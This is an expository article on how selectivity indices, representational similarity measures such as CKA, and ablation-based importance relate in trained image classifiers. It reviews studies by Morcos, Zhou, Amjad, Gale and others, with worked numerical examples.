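# Selectivity, representational similarity and importance as measures of a neural network's internals

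## What selectivity, similarity and importance measure

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a simple non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation, or activity, for that input. A common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. In a classifier, a final step called the readout combines the activities of the last layer into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are mostly right. It doesn't specify what each unit should do, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out what a unit contributes.

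In a fully connected layer, every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small filter slides over the image and produces a feature map, with one activity for each position. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses "unit" for both a single neuron in a fully connected layer and an entire feature map in a convolutional layer, as *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) did earlier.

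Researchers describe units and layers by what they respond to (selectivity), by how closely they resemble other units or layers (similarity), and by what the network loses without them (importance). *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviews all three approaches as tools that neuroscience and machine learning share. Inferences from one measure to another are easy to make, but they are safe only if the measures track the same property. Someone who finds a unit that is active only for pictures of dogs may conclude that the network uses it to recognise dogs, which infers importance from selectivity. Concluding that a network could do without one of two nearly identical layers likewise infers importance from similarity.

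All three measurements start from a table of one layer's activities, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses this layout throughout its survey. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) defines a neuron as its column, the vector of its responses over a dataset, and a layer as the space that its neurons' vectors span. A selectivity index summarises one column using the class labels, and a similarity score compares two columns or two tables. Neither calculation uses the weights that lead out of the layer, but importance depends on them, because measuring it means overwriting a column and running the rest of the network.

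### Selectivity

The class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, which they adapted from neuroscience, starts from a unit's average activity for each class in the test set. Let M be the highest of these class averages and R the average over all the other classes. Then

selectivity = (M − R) / (M + R)

For activity that is never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same average for every class) to 1 (active for one class only). For a convolutional unit, activity is first averaged over the feature map. A unit with M = 0.9 and R = 0.1 scores 0.8. Doubling all its activities leaves the score unchanged, since the factor cancels, but adding a constant changes it. For example, adding 1 to every activity lowers the score to 0.8 / 3.0, or about 0.27, although the unit separates the classes exactly as well as before.

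Morcos and colleagues note that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low selectivity score. With ten equally frequent classes, a unit that is 1 for a single class and 0 for the other nine has a selectivity of 1, while a unit that is 1 for five classes and 0 for the other five has a selectivity of 0.38. Yet the five-class unit provides more information about the class. Its activity always halves the list of candidates, which gives 1 bit, while the one-class unit gives 0.47 bits on average because nine times out of ten it rules out only one class. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much knowing a unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the class.

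*Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) adds an information-theoretic counterpart of the selectivity index. It measures how far the distribution of a unit's activity on each class departs from its distribution over all inputs, and takes the largest value. The one-class unit again scores higher, at 3.3 bits to the other unit's 1 bit. So the two units rank differently by selectivity than by informativeness, even before anything is removed from the network.

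A unit might also respond to something other than class. A unit tuned to vertical stripes could have a class selectivity near 0 if stripes appear equally often in every class. Morcos and colleagues did not measure selectivity for such features, and a low class selectivity index is not evidence that a unit lacks it.

### Similarity

For two units, the usual score is the Pearson correlation of their columns:

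r = average of (a − ā)(b − b̄) / (σa σb)

Here a and b are the activities of the two units on the same input, ā and b̄ are their means, and σa and σb are their standard deviations. The score runs from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues computed it between units in the same layer, both within one network and across separately trained networks. They chose it because it does not depend on the scale of the activities. Adding a constant to a unit's activity also leaves the score unchanged. Because correlation measures only linear relations, they repeated the comparison across networks with mutual information, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first convolutional layer stayed the same. If a unit's activity never varies, its standard deviation is zero and its correlation with any unit is undefined.

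Correlation between single units misses resemblance that is spread over several. Two networks may hold the same information in a layer but divide it differently among the units, so that no unit in the first has a close match in the second. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole layers and gets around this. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, take the activity tables X and Y of two layers for the same inputs, subtract from each column its mean, and compute, in the linear version that they mostly use,

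CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The matrix YᵀX holds the dot product of every column of Y with every column of X, so the numerator adds up how strongly each unit of one layer covaries with each unit of the other. Equivalently, if we list how similar each layer's responses are for every pair of inputs, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two layers' lists. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA this way in terms of the matrices that hold these similarities. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the layers may have different numbers of units.

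Linear CKA is unchanged by a reordering, rotation or reflection of the units, by a common factor applied to all activities, and (because of the centring) by a constant added to any unit. It can change when one unit is rescaled relative to the others, or under other invertible linear transformations. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They proved that a score unchanged by every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs, a condition that wide convolutional layers can meet. They also argued that a measure should be sensitive to such transformations because training is.

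Rotating a layer's activations leaves CKA unchanged but can change selectivity, because selectivity depends on the choice of axes and CKA depends only on the overall arrangement of the inputs in the space. Suppose a layer has two units, one equal to 1 on class A only and the other equal to 1 on class B only. Both have selectivity 1. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and one of the new units has activity 0.71 on both classes, so its selectivity is 0. The CKA between the old layer and the new one is still exactly 1.

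CKA also gives most weight to the directions along which the activities vary most. Kornblith and colleagues show this by rewriting the formula as a sum over pairs of principal components, each weighted by the variance it explains. A readout can weight the directions differently. If it puts large weights on a direction with little variance, that direction can determine many of its answers, yet two layers that differ only in that direction will have a CKA close to 1.

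Representative Substitution is another measure of whether other units can substitute for a target unit. It is the share of units in a layer that respond more strongly than the target unit to an image generated to match the target's preferred stimulus.

### Importance

Researchers measure a unit's importance by ablating it, which means fixing its activity at a constant so that it no longer carries information about the input, then running the network again with everything else unchanged. The unit's importance is the resulting drop in accuracy, or rise in the loss (the error score that training minimises). Because the ablated unit passes on the same amount for every input, ablating it is equivalent to deleting it and shifting the biases of the next layer. The size of the shift depends on the constant, and researchers don't agree on which constant to use.

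Zero ablation sets a unit's activity to 0, while mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a reference set of inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which studies language models, describes zero ablation as typically out of distribution, meaning that it puts the network in a state unlike those it normally enters. The concern is greatest for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, because every component adds its output to one shared running total. Zeroing even an irrelevant component can therefore disrupt relevant ones in later layers, which is why zero ablation has a reputation for being the more aggressive method, according to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024). In a ReLU network,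 by contrast, zero is a unit's ordinary "off" state, and mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in the image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues studied.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, offer an explanation for both cases. Replacing an activity with a constant deletes information, and researchers want to measure the effect of that deletion. But the constant can also insert false information, because the rest of the network may respond as if the input were of a certain kind, or may receive a combination of signals that never arose in training. Li and Janson call this unwanted effect spoofing. To reduce it, they search for the constant that does the least damage. Every constant deletes the same information, so any damage beyond that minimum must come from spoofing.

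They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation, and 17.7 per cent as much as resample ablation, which inserts the component's activity on another, randomly drawn input. On this task, most of the importance measured by the standard methods came from the replacement value. This is one small model and one narrow task, but the gap is large enough that an importance score means little unless the ablation method is reported with it.

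A second choice is how many units to ablate at once. Amjad and colleagues argue against ablating them one at a time, because most networks have far more units than they need and losing one often changes almost nothing. This is called redundancy, meaning that other units can do what the ablated unit did. In cumulative ablation, researchers remove more and more units and track accuracy. Morcos and colleagues did this in several random orders per network to see how much a network relies on individual units. Amjad and colleagues ranked units by a measure such as selectivity, then removed them once from the top down and once from the bottom up. If the measure tracks importance, accuracy should fall sooner when the highest-ranking units are removed first than when the lowest-ranking ones are.

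The measured damage also depends on which inputs are counted. In a network with 1,000 equally frequent classes, if removing a unit reduces accuracy on one class to zero and leaves the other 999 unchanged, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues therefore distinguish the drop in overall accuracy from the largest drop for any single class. A selectivity index singles out one class by construction, so the single-class drop is arguably the fairer comparison.

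When running the network again for every unit would take too much computation, researchers estimate the effect from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when a unit's activity changes slightly. Li and Janson object that this estimate is local, even when averaged over many inputs, and can misjudge a component's overall importance in a highly non-linear network.

### Comparing two rankings

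Selectivity ranges from 0 to 1, importance is measured in percentage points or units of loss, and the relation between them may not be linear. Researchers who compare the two, such as Morcos and colleagues, therefore often report the Spearman correlation. This is the Pearson correlation between the units' ranks on the two measures, with tied units given their average rank. A value of 1 means that the two orders are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other.

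Spearman correlation compares ranks and ignores how large the differences between units are. If ablation makes no real difference for nine units in ten, the order among those units is mostly noise, and that noise counts towards the correlation as much as the order of the few units that matter. The correlation can therefore be low even when the relation is strong among the most important units.

Rank correlations can also compare two versions of the same measure. Li and Janson compared several rankings of GPT-2 small's components with a reference ranking from a task-specific method, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on a matched prompt with different names. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for ablation with the best constant. All these methods are meant to measure importance, so a correlation of 0.6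 between selectivity and importance would seem less low when compared with these values than with 1.

### A network of three units

Everything can be computed by hand in a small example. Inputs belong to class A or class B, equally often. Units u1 and u2 are both 1 on A and 0 on B, and u3 is always 1. The score for A is u1 + u2 + 0.25, the score for B is 0.5 times u3, and the higher score wins. The scores for A and B are 2.25 and 0.5 on an A input, and 0.25 and 0.5 on a B input, so the network is always right.

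Units u1 and u2 both have selectivity 1. Their correlation is also 1, which makes u2 a perfect duplicate of u1. Unit u3 has selectivity 0, and its correlation with anything is undefined because u3 never varies. The table shows by how many percentage points each ablation lowers accuracy.

| Ablated | Zero | Mean | Resample | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| u3 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
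| u1 and u2 together | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When u1 is set to zero, u2 still raises the score for A to 1.25, and no answer changes. If u2 is also set to zero, the score for A is only 0.25, below 0.5, so the network gets every A input wrong. Setting u3 alone to zero reduces the score for B to 0, and the network classifies every B input as A. Measured by zero ablation of single units, the unselective unit u3 is therefore important and the selective unit u1 is not.

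Mean ablation reverses the order. The mean of u3 is 1, its usual value, so fixing it there changes nothing. The mean of u1 is 0.5, and fixing it there raises the score for A on B inputs from 0.25 to 0.75. This is above 0.5, so the network now gets every B input wrong. A class-by-class check would therefore show damage in B, the class for which u1 was never active.

Across the three units, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and importance is −1 under zero ablation and 1 under mean ablation. It is undefined when the best constant replaces a unit's activity, because every unit then has zero importance when ablated alone. The activities, weights and inputs are the same in all three cases.

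Layer similarity is no better as a guide. Setting u3 to zero makes half the answers wrong, yet the linear CKA between the intact layer and the altered one is exactly 1, because u3 is constant and centring removes any constant. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks behave differently, their activities must differ somewhere, unless the final layer accounts for the difference in behaviour, but a given similarity score may not detect where the activities differ. They add that networks that behave alike may have dissimilar activities, and conclude that one cannot in general expect similarity of activities and similarity of outputs to correlate.

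u3 is arguably an unfair example, because it carries no information and acts as a bias. Its apparent importance is entirely spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, as the zero in the last column confirms. If we use the best constant and take the two duplicates together, the selective units are the ones that matter. Even with these corrections, selectivity and importance still differ in a case from Amjad and colleagues. Two units are each on or off at random, and the class is A when exactly one of them is on. Each unit is on for half of the A inputs and half of the B inputs, so each has selectivity 0 and carries no information about the class on its own. The units are also uncorrelated with each other. A later layer that combines them can still classify perfectly, but fixing either one at any constant reduces accuracy to chance.

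The definitions allow selectivity, similarity and importance to agree or disagree, whichever ablation is used. Training might produce few duplicates and few of those either-or combinations, in which case a selective unit would usually be important, or it might produce many. Only measurements on trained networks can show which happens.

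## Class selectivity and ablation in three image classifiers

In 2018 Morcos and colleagues, then at DeepMind, measured selectivity and importance on the same units of three trained networks. They originally wanted to know why some networks generalise (classify images they have never seen) while others only memorise their training set. They reasoned that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so damaging a randomly chosen unit is more likely to disrupt something the network uses.

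To test this, they shuffled the labels of some training images, so the networks could get those images right only by memorising them. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster under cumulative ablation than networks trained on true labels. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units, protected the memorising networks only until the fraction of units ablated reached about the fraction switched off in training. The pattern also held without shuffling. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same layout and training images, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. In another 192 networks with varied training settings, the area under the ablation curve, which is large when a network stays accurate after many units are removed, had a Spearman correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

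Networks that generalise well therefore rely little on any one unit. Yet much earlier research had focused on units that respond to a single class or feature. Morcos and colleagues asked whether these units matter more than the rest.

### The networks and the procedure

The smallest network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which all layers are fully connected. It had two hidden layers of 128 units each and classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a set of greyscale images. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network that classified the small colour images of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Its layers grew from 64 feature maps to 512, with 2,816 in total. The third was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. It classified ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. All three networks used ReLU activations and were ordinary image classifiers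 for 2018, and the results apply to networks of that kind and time.

Morcos and colleagues computed each unit's class selectivity index on the test set. They then ablated each unit by setting its activation to zero, recorded the change in test loss, and calculated the Spearman correlation between selectivity and loss change.

Zero ablation affects selective and unselective units differently. A unit with a selectivity of 1 already outputs zero for every image outside its class, so ablating it can only damage performance on that class, which has little effect on a loss averaged over all images. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reported that selectivity predicts damage to individual classes reasonably well.

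Morcos and colleagues set ablated units to zero because mean ablation had done more damage when they removed feature maps cumulatively from CIFAR-10 networks, fixing every position in a map at its own mean. One plausible reason is that mean ablation leaves a selective unit weakly active on every image, including the many on which it is normally inactive. Amjad and colleagues did not always get this result. Zero ablation did less damage in their ReLU networks with dropout, but mean ablation sometimes did less in networks trained with a penalty on large weights. All the correlations that Morcos and colleagues report are for zero ablation. Changing the ablation value alone reversed the sign of the correlation in the three-unit network of the previous section.

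### The correlations

| Network | All layers pooled | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.095 | Not reported |
| 11-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | −0.428 | Negative mainly in early layers, no relation in later ones |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | No coefficient in the text; selective feature maps no more important than others | No relation in later layers |

On MNIST, many highly selective units did almost no damage when ablated. The coefficient of 0.095 is hard to distinguish from zero. If it comes from the 256 units of a single network, two unrelated rankings would give a coefficient at least that far from zero about one time in eight.

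In the CIFAR-10 network, by contrast, more selective feature maps tended to matter less, the opposite of what people usually assume. The rank correlation was −0.428, so a unit's selectivity rank accounts for about 18 per cent of the variance in its importance rank. That is a moderate relation, although Morcos and colleagues call selectivity a poor predictor of importance.

Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, note that ablating most units had little effect on accuracy, so noise in the ranking may have weakened the correlations.

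### What pooling the layers does

Selectivity rose with depth in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and in all three networks ablation did more damage in early layers than in later ones. These two trends are enough to produce a negative correlation between selectivity and importance across the whole network, even if the two are unrelated or positively related within every layer.

Suppose an early layer has three units with selectivities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and ablating them raises the loss by 7, 8 and 9 arbitrary units, respectively. A late layer has three units with selectivities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and ablating them raises the loss by 1, 2 and 3. Within each layer, more selective units are more important, so the Spearman correlation between selectivity and importance is 1, but across all six units it is −0.54.

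The covariance, which is the numerator of the Pearson correlation, splits exactly into a part from within the layers and a part from the differences between them. For selectivity S and damage D,

cov(S, D) = average within-layer cov(S, D) + cov(layer mean of S, layer mean of D)

where each layer counts in proportion to its number of units. In the example the within-layer part is +0.067 and the between-layer part is −0.75, for a total of −0.683. Pooling can also hide a relation. If the mean damage in the two layers differed by 0.53 instead of 6, the two parts would cancel and the pooled covariance would be zero, although the correlation within each layer would still be 1.

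Simpson's paradox is the reversal of an association between a population and its subgroups. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) argue in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* that it is more common than people think, and most likely to occur when researchers carry a conclusion from one level to another, such as from a population to its subgroups.

Amjad and colleagues used the paradox to reconcile their results with those of Morcos and colleagues. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST and ranked the units by mutual information with the class. In the networks with dropout, most first-layer units had less mutual information than any second-layer unit. Removing the lowest-ranked units in the whole network therefore removed almost only first-layer units, which provide the general features from which the second layer builds its class-specific ones.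 Accuracy collapsed, so high mutual information seemed to indicate that a unit was unimportant. When Amjad and colleagues ranked and removed units within one layer at a time, both mutual information and their version of selectivity were generally positively related to importance. They concluded that researchers should not compare these measures across layers.

The MNIST coefficient of 0.095 may well hide a positive relation of this kind, since the dataset is the same and the network is similar. Pooling across layers can't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result, though, because Morcos and colleagues still found a negative relation in early layers when they computed the correlation for each layer separately. They give no coefficients for single layers, so how much of the −0.428 comes from pooling is unknown. The positive result of Amjad and colleagues also became unclear when they trained with batch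 normalisation, which Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks, so it may not carry over to those networks.

In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) later found negative correlations within single layers between a unit's selectivity and the change in loss when it was deleted. They used a nearly identical selectivity index on AlexNet and VGG-19, two image classifiers trained on ImageNet, and deleted units one at a time from two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each. In the earlier layer, the Spearman correlation was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19. In the later layer, it was −0.09 and −0.10, which is weak but statistically distinguishable from zero with so many units. Most convolutional layers also showed a negative correlation.

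Kanda and colleagues tested only the five images per class on which the networks performed best, and the typical deletion raised the loss by less than 0.1 per cent. Even so, pooling across layers cannot explain a correlation within one layer. They also found the negative relation in higher layers, where Morcos and colleagues had found none, and suggested that differences in architecture or training might explain the discrepancy.

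### Mutual information and weight size

The selectivity index undervalues units that carry information about several classes, which might explain its weak correlations with importance. Morcos and colleagues repeated the experiments with mutual information and found that it was generally a poor predictor of importance too, although the results were somewhat less consistent. In the CIFAR-10 network, mutual information and importance seemed to be somewhat related in the very early and very late layers.

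When there are many classes, the index is also an unreliable test of whether a unit detects just one. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) gives the example of a unit that scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. A strong response to one class barely changes an average over hundreds, so a unit can look highly selective for two unrelated things. The index can also be close to zero (0.06 in one example) even when the images that activate a unit most all belong to a single class.

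Morcos and colleagues also compared selectivity with the L1 norm of each filter, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Earlier work on pruning, the removal of parts of a network to make it smaller, had found that the L1 norm predicts how much removing a filter damages the network. If selectivity also predicted importance, they argued, the two measures should be correlated. They found no correlation in the ImageNet network and a negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network.

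This is weaker evidence than the ablations. Two measures can each have a correlation of 0.7 with importance and be uncorrelated with each other, because they may reflect different parts of it. The comparison makes it less likely that importance is unpredictable. Barrett and colleagues list the summed absolute weights among the best known signals of a feature map's importance.

That finding applies to whole filters and does not extend easily to single weights. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked individual weights in CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet classifiers by size and by effect on accuracy. At most about 25 per cent of the weights in the top tenth by size were also in the top tenth by effect, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance.

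### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, a common training step, subtracts a unit's average over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Morcos and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without it, four of each. Without it, many feature maps were highly selective, and others were dead, meaning they never became active and scored 0. The networks trained with batch normalisation had much lower selectivity and higher mutual information, and they withstood cumulative ablation better.

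A unit can have lower selectivity and higher mutual information if it responds to more classes, like the five-class unit in the previous section. Some of the fall in selectivity may instead come from batch normalisation, whose learned offset can add a constant to a unit's activity and so lower the index.

Amjad and colleagues found that batch normalisation in their fully connected networks was associated with higher mutual information and higher selectivity on their information-theoretic measure, especially with ReLU. They suggest that more units were active in the deeper layers. They also used dropout in those networks, which complicates the comparison, but whether batch normalisation makes units less selective seems to depend on the measure used.

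### Whether selective units are harmful

Morcos and colleagues suggested from these results that highly selective units "may actually be *harmful* to network performance", and added that further work would have to settle the question. They had measured how a unit's selectivity relates to the damage from removing it. A negative correlation between the two does not establish harm, because removing selective units may only do less damage than removing others. It would be evidence of harm if the loss fell when a selective unit was removed. Kanda and colleagues found such units, but the effects were tiny, and the units helped with their own class. The batch normalisation result doesn't establish harm either, because batch normalisation changes much else about training besides selectivity.

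A more basic limit of ablation is that it only tests whether a finished network depends on a unit. Other units may supply the same information, and the network may have needed selective units while it was learning. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), which Morcos co-wrote, makes both points, and its experiments discourage selectivity during training instead. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating selective units does more damage early in training than later. The 2018 experiments could not have revealed this difference because they used fully trained networks.

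In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a post for a general audience, Morcos and Barrett (2018) stated the result more broadly, saying that "cat neurons", which respond only to cats, were no more important than "confusing" neurons with no obvious preference. They treat selective units and interpretable units as the same thing, but a unit tuned to stripes is easy to interpret and may have almost no class selectivity. Morcos and colleagues were more careful in the original study, leaving open whether their results would apply to feature selectivity.

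*Selectivity considered harmful* describes work by Ukita (2018), who found that ablating units with a strong preference for one orientation reduced accuracy more than ablating units with a weak preference. According to Amjad and colleagues, this effect appeared in shallow layers, while ablation in deeper layers had little overall effect. Morcos and colleagues found the negative relation between class selectivity and importance in early layers too. The feature maps there that looked unselective and important may have been selective for orientations or textures that many classes share.

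## Ablation measured class by class

Morcos and colleagues judged a unit's importance by the change in loss over all classes, which barely reflects damage to a single class. Bolei Zhou, Yiyou Sun, David Bau and Antonio Torralba addressed this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, published the same year, by ablating one unit at a time and measuring the damage to each class separately.

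They trained AlexNet and ResNet18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) on ImageNet and on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. To ablate a unit, they set its weights and bias to zero, so its output was zero for every image. They measured accuracy on held-out images, 50 per class for ImageNet and 200 per class for Places.

### Overall damage and damage to one class

Each ablation yields one overall accuracy drop and one accuracy drop for each class. Every class here has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops. The largest class drop is called the maximum class accuracy drop, and Zhou and colleagues use it to measure how much a unit matters to any single class.

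One unit in conv5, the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, responds to beds. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. An average drop of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to a net 73 points, so those two classes account for roughly half of it. Ablating another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

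For more than half of the units in conv5, ablating that unit alone lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. But in the three convolutional layers that Zhou and colleagues plotted, ablating a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

Picking the worst-hit of several hundred classes exaggerates the damage, because some classes will lose accuracy by chance. Suppose that ablating a unit makes a random 1 per cent of images newly wrong and another 1 per cent newly right. The worst-hit class would then typically lose about 3 points on Places (365 classes of 200 images each) and about 8 on ImageNet (1,000 classes of 50). Chance is therefore unlikely to explain drops of more than 10 points on Places, but similar drops on ImageNet would be weaker evidence of a real effect.

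Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups. For each class, they removed the conv5 unit whose loss lowered accuracy on that class the most, then repeated the search among the remaining units. On average, removing 5 of the layer's 256 units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing 10 lowered it by more than 40. Removing units at random made almost no difference. Because this greedy search chooses units by how much their removal lowers accuracy, it shows that a class depends on a small group of units, but not that a selectivity index would find them.

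A control experiment tested whether ablating a random direction in a layer's activity space does as much damage as ablating a unit. The activities of conv5 in AlexNet and of the last block of layers in ResNet18 were randomly rotated, and one rotated coordinate was set to zero. The worst-hit class generally lost less accuracy than when a real unit was ablated. For overall accuracy, units mattered only slightly more than random directions. The control also accounts for the possibility that the worst-hit class was just unlucky, since that affects random directions just as much. Linear CKA is unaffected by rotation, so it cannot detect this difference between units and random directions, which clearly matters for individual classes.

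How much a class depends on single units varies with training. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet's convolutional layers, the maximum class drops shrank in all of them. When they instead applied dropout to conv5, switching off half its units at random during training, the drops shrank greatly in conv5 and grew in conv4, the layer before it. The network with dropout was only about 2 per cent less accurate, so a network can spread class information over many units with little loss of accuracy.

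### Selectivity and the worst-hit class

Zhou and colleagues then compared the damage with four attributes of each unit. Class selectivity is the index Morcos and colleagues used. Class correlation is the highest correlation between the unit's activity and the probability the network assigns to a class. Concept alignment is the best overlap between the image regions that activate the unit and regions that people labelled with one of 1,198 visual concepts. The fourth is the L1 norm of the unit's weights.

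They recorded drops as negative numbers, which makes the signs of their Spearman correlations easy to misread. A positive correlation with selectivity means that ablating a more selective unit does less damage, and a negative one means that it does more. The table describes in words the results for AlexNet trained on Places.

| As this attribute rises | Damage to overall accuracy | Damage to the worst-hit class |
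|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | Falls | Rises, among the strongest relations |
| Class correlation | Falls | Rises, among the strongest relations |
| Concept alignment | Falls | Rises, less strongly |
| L1 norm | Rises | Rises |

The relation between selectivity and importance thus changes sign depending on how damage is defined, even in the same network under the same ablations. Zhou and colleagues call the class-level correlations for selectivity and class correlation particularly strong, while Martin (2021) calls them weak in the doctoral thesis *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (University of Bristol).

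Two features of the method may contribute to the result. First, as in the experiments of Morcos and colleagues, zeroing a unit that responds to only one class can damage only that class, but this does not determine how large the damage is. Second, the correlations pool units from different layers, so trends with depth may affect them, as they affected the correlations of Morcos and colleagues.

A harder test is to predict which class's accuracy will drop most when a unit is ablated. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet on Places from different random starting weights. They fitted logistic regression classifiers to the conv5 units of three copies and tested them on the other two. One classifier used each unit's selectivity for every class, another used its correlation with every class, and a third used its alignment with every concept. An ensemble averaged the three classifiers'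 predictions. Each conv5 layer has 256 units, so the percentages can be converted into counts.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Units right out of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity | 38.08% | 195 |
| Class correlation | 38.28% | 196 |
| Concept alignment | 38.67% | 198 |
| Ensemble of all three | 39.06% | 200 |

Combining the measures gained two units over the best single measure. With 512 test units, each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, so there is no real evidence that any of the four beats the others.

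The classifier was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 0.27 per cent for random guessing among 365 classes. A fairer baseline would be always guessing the class that is most often hit hardest, but Zhou and colleagues don't report that figure. The classifier might have scored higher with more training units, since it had only 768 for 365 possible answers and could never predict a class that was missing from its training labels.

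### How a high index can mislead

The selectivity index could be part of the problem. Suppose there are ten classes of 100 images each, and a unit has activity 1 on 10 images of class A and on one image of every other class, and activity 0 on the rest. Its average activity is 0.10 on class A and 0.01 on each other class, so its index is 0.09 / 0.11, or 0.82, even though it is inactive on 90 of the 100 images in class A.

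A second unit has activity 1.1 on every image of class A and 1.0 on every other image. Its index is 0.1 / 2.1, or about 0.05, but a threshold between 1.0 and 1.1 separates class A from the rest without error.

The 90 missed images also limit how important the first unit can be. Zero ablation changes nothing for an image on which the unit is already off, so ablating it can lower accuracy on class A by at most 10 points, whatever later layers do with its output. The index depends on how much more a unit responds to one class than to the others, so a high index doesn't show how many images of the class activate the unit. In a network trained on MNIST, Martin found a unit that only one image activated, which gave it an index of 1.

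Ella Gale, Martin and colleagues at Bristol compared several alternatives in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. Precision is the share of a unit's most active images (usually the top 60) that come from the most common class among them. Informedness is the share of a class that activates the unit above a threshold (the hit rate) minus the share of all other images that do so, using the class and threshold that maximise the difference. In the example above, informedness is 0.09 for the unit with an index of 0.82 and 1 for the unit with an index of 0.05. Recall at 95 per cent precision is the largest share of a class that a threshold can capture while at least 95 per cent of the captured images come from that class.

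Gale and colleagues computed these scores for 5,210 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. In the last of these layers, 1,487 of 2,239 units had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The unit with the layer's highest index, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11 over its top 100 images. Across units, the measures correlated only weakly or moderately.

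| | Index | Recall at 95% precision | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Index | | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Recall at 95% precision | | | 0.10 |

These values are low for measures that are all called selectivity, so a weak correlation between selectivity and importance may result as much from the choice of selectivity measure as from the network.

One AlexNet unit has an index of 0.92 for Monarch butterflies. Its precision is 0.98, because 59 of its 60 most active images are Monarchs. But the dataset contains 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs, so a threshold that includes only those 60 images finds about 5 per cent of the class. A lower threshold includes more Monarchs, but also far more images from other classes. Seventy-two Monarch images don't activate the unit at all.

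The unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, also prefers Monarchs. Even if its best threshold catches every Monarch, a score of 0.91 allows 9 per cent of the other images through, which is about 65,000 images. About 98 per cent of the images above the threshold would then show something else. (Gale and colleagues put the figure above 99 per cent, slightly more than their own counts allow.)

This is partly because only one image in 580 is a Monarch. A later layer that adds up many poor detectors may still classify well, so a unit with a low hit rate or many false alarms can still be important. Gale and colleagues accept that removing selective units tends to hurt the corresponding classes more than others, but they object to calling such units object detectors.

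They found the same pattern in units that earlier work had used concept alignment to label as bus detectors in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, two later image classifiers. They tested 49 of these units on 100,000 images, 300 of which showed buses. Nearly all the bus images activated each unit to some degree, but so did 22 to 97 per cent of the other images. No unit had more than 58 bus images among the 100 that activated it most, and several had none.

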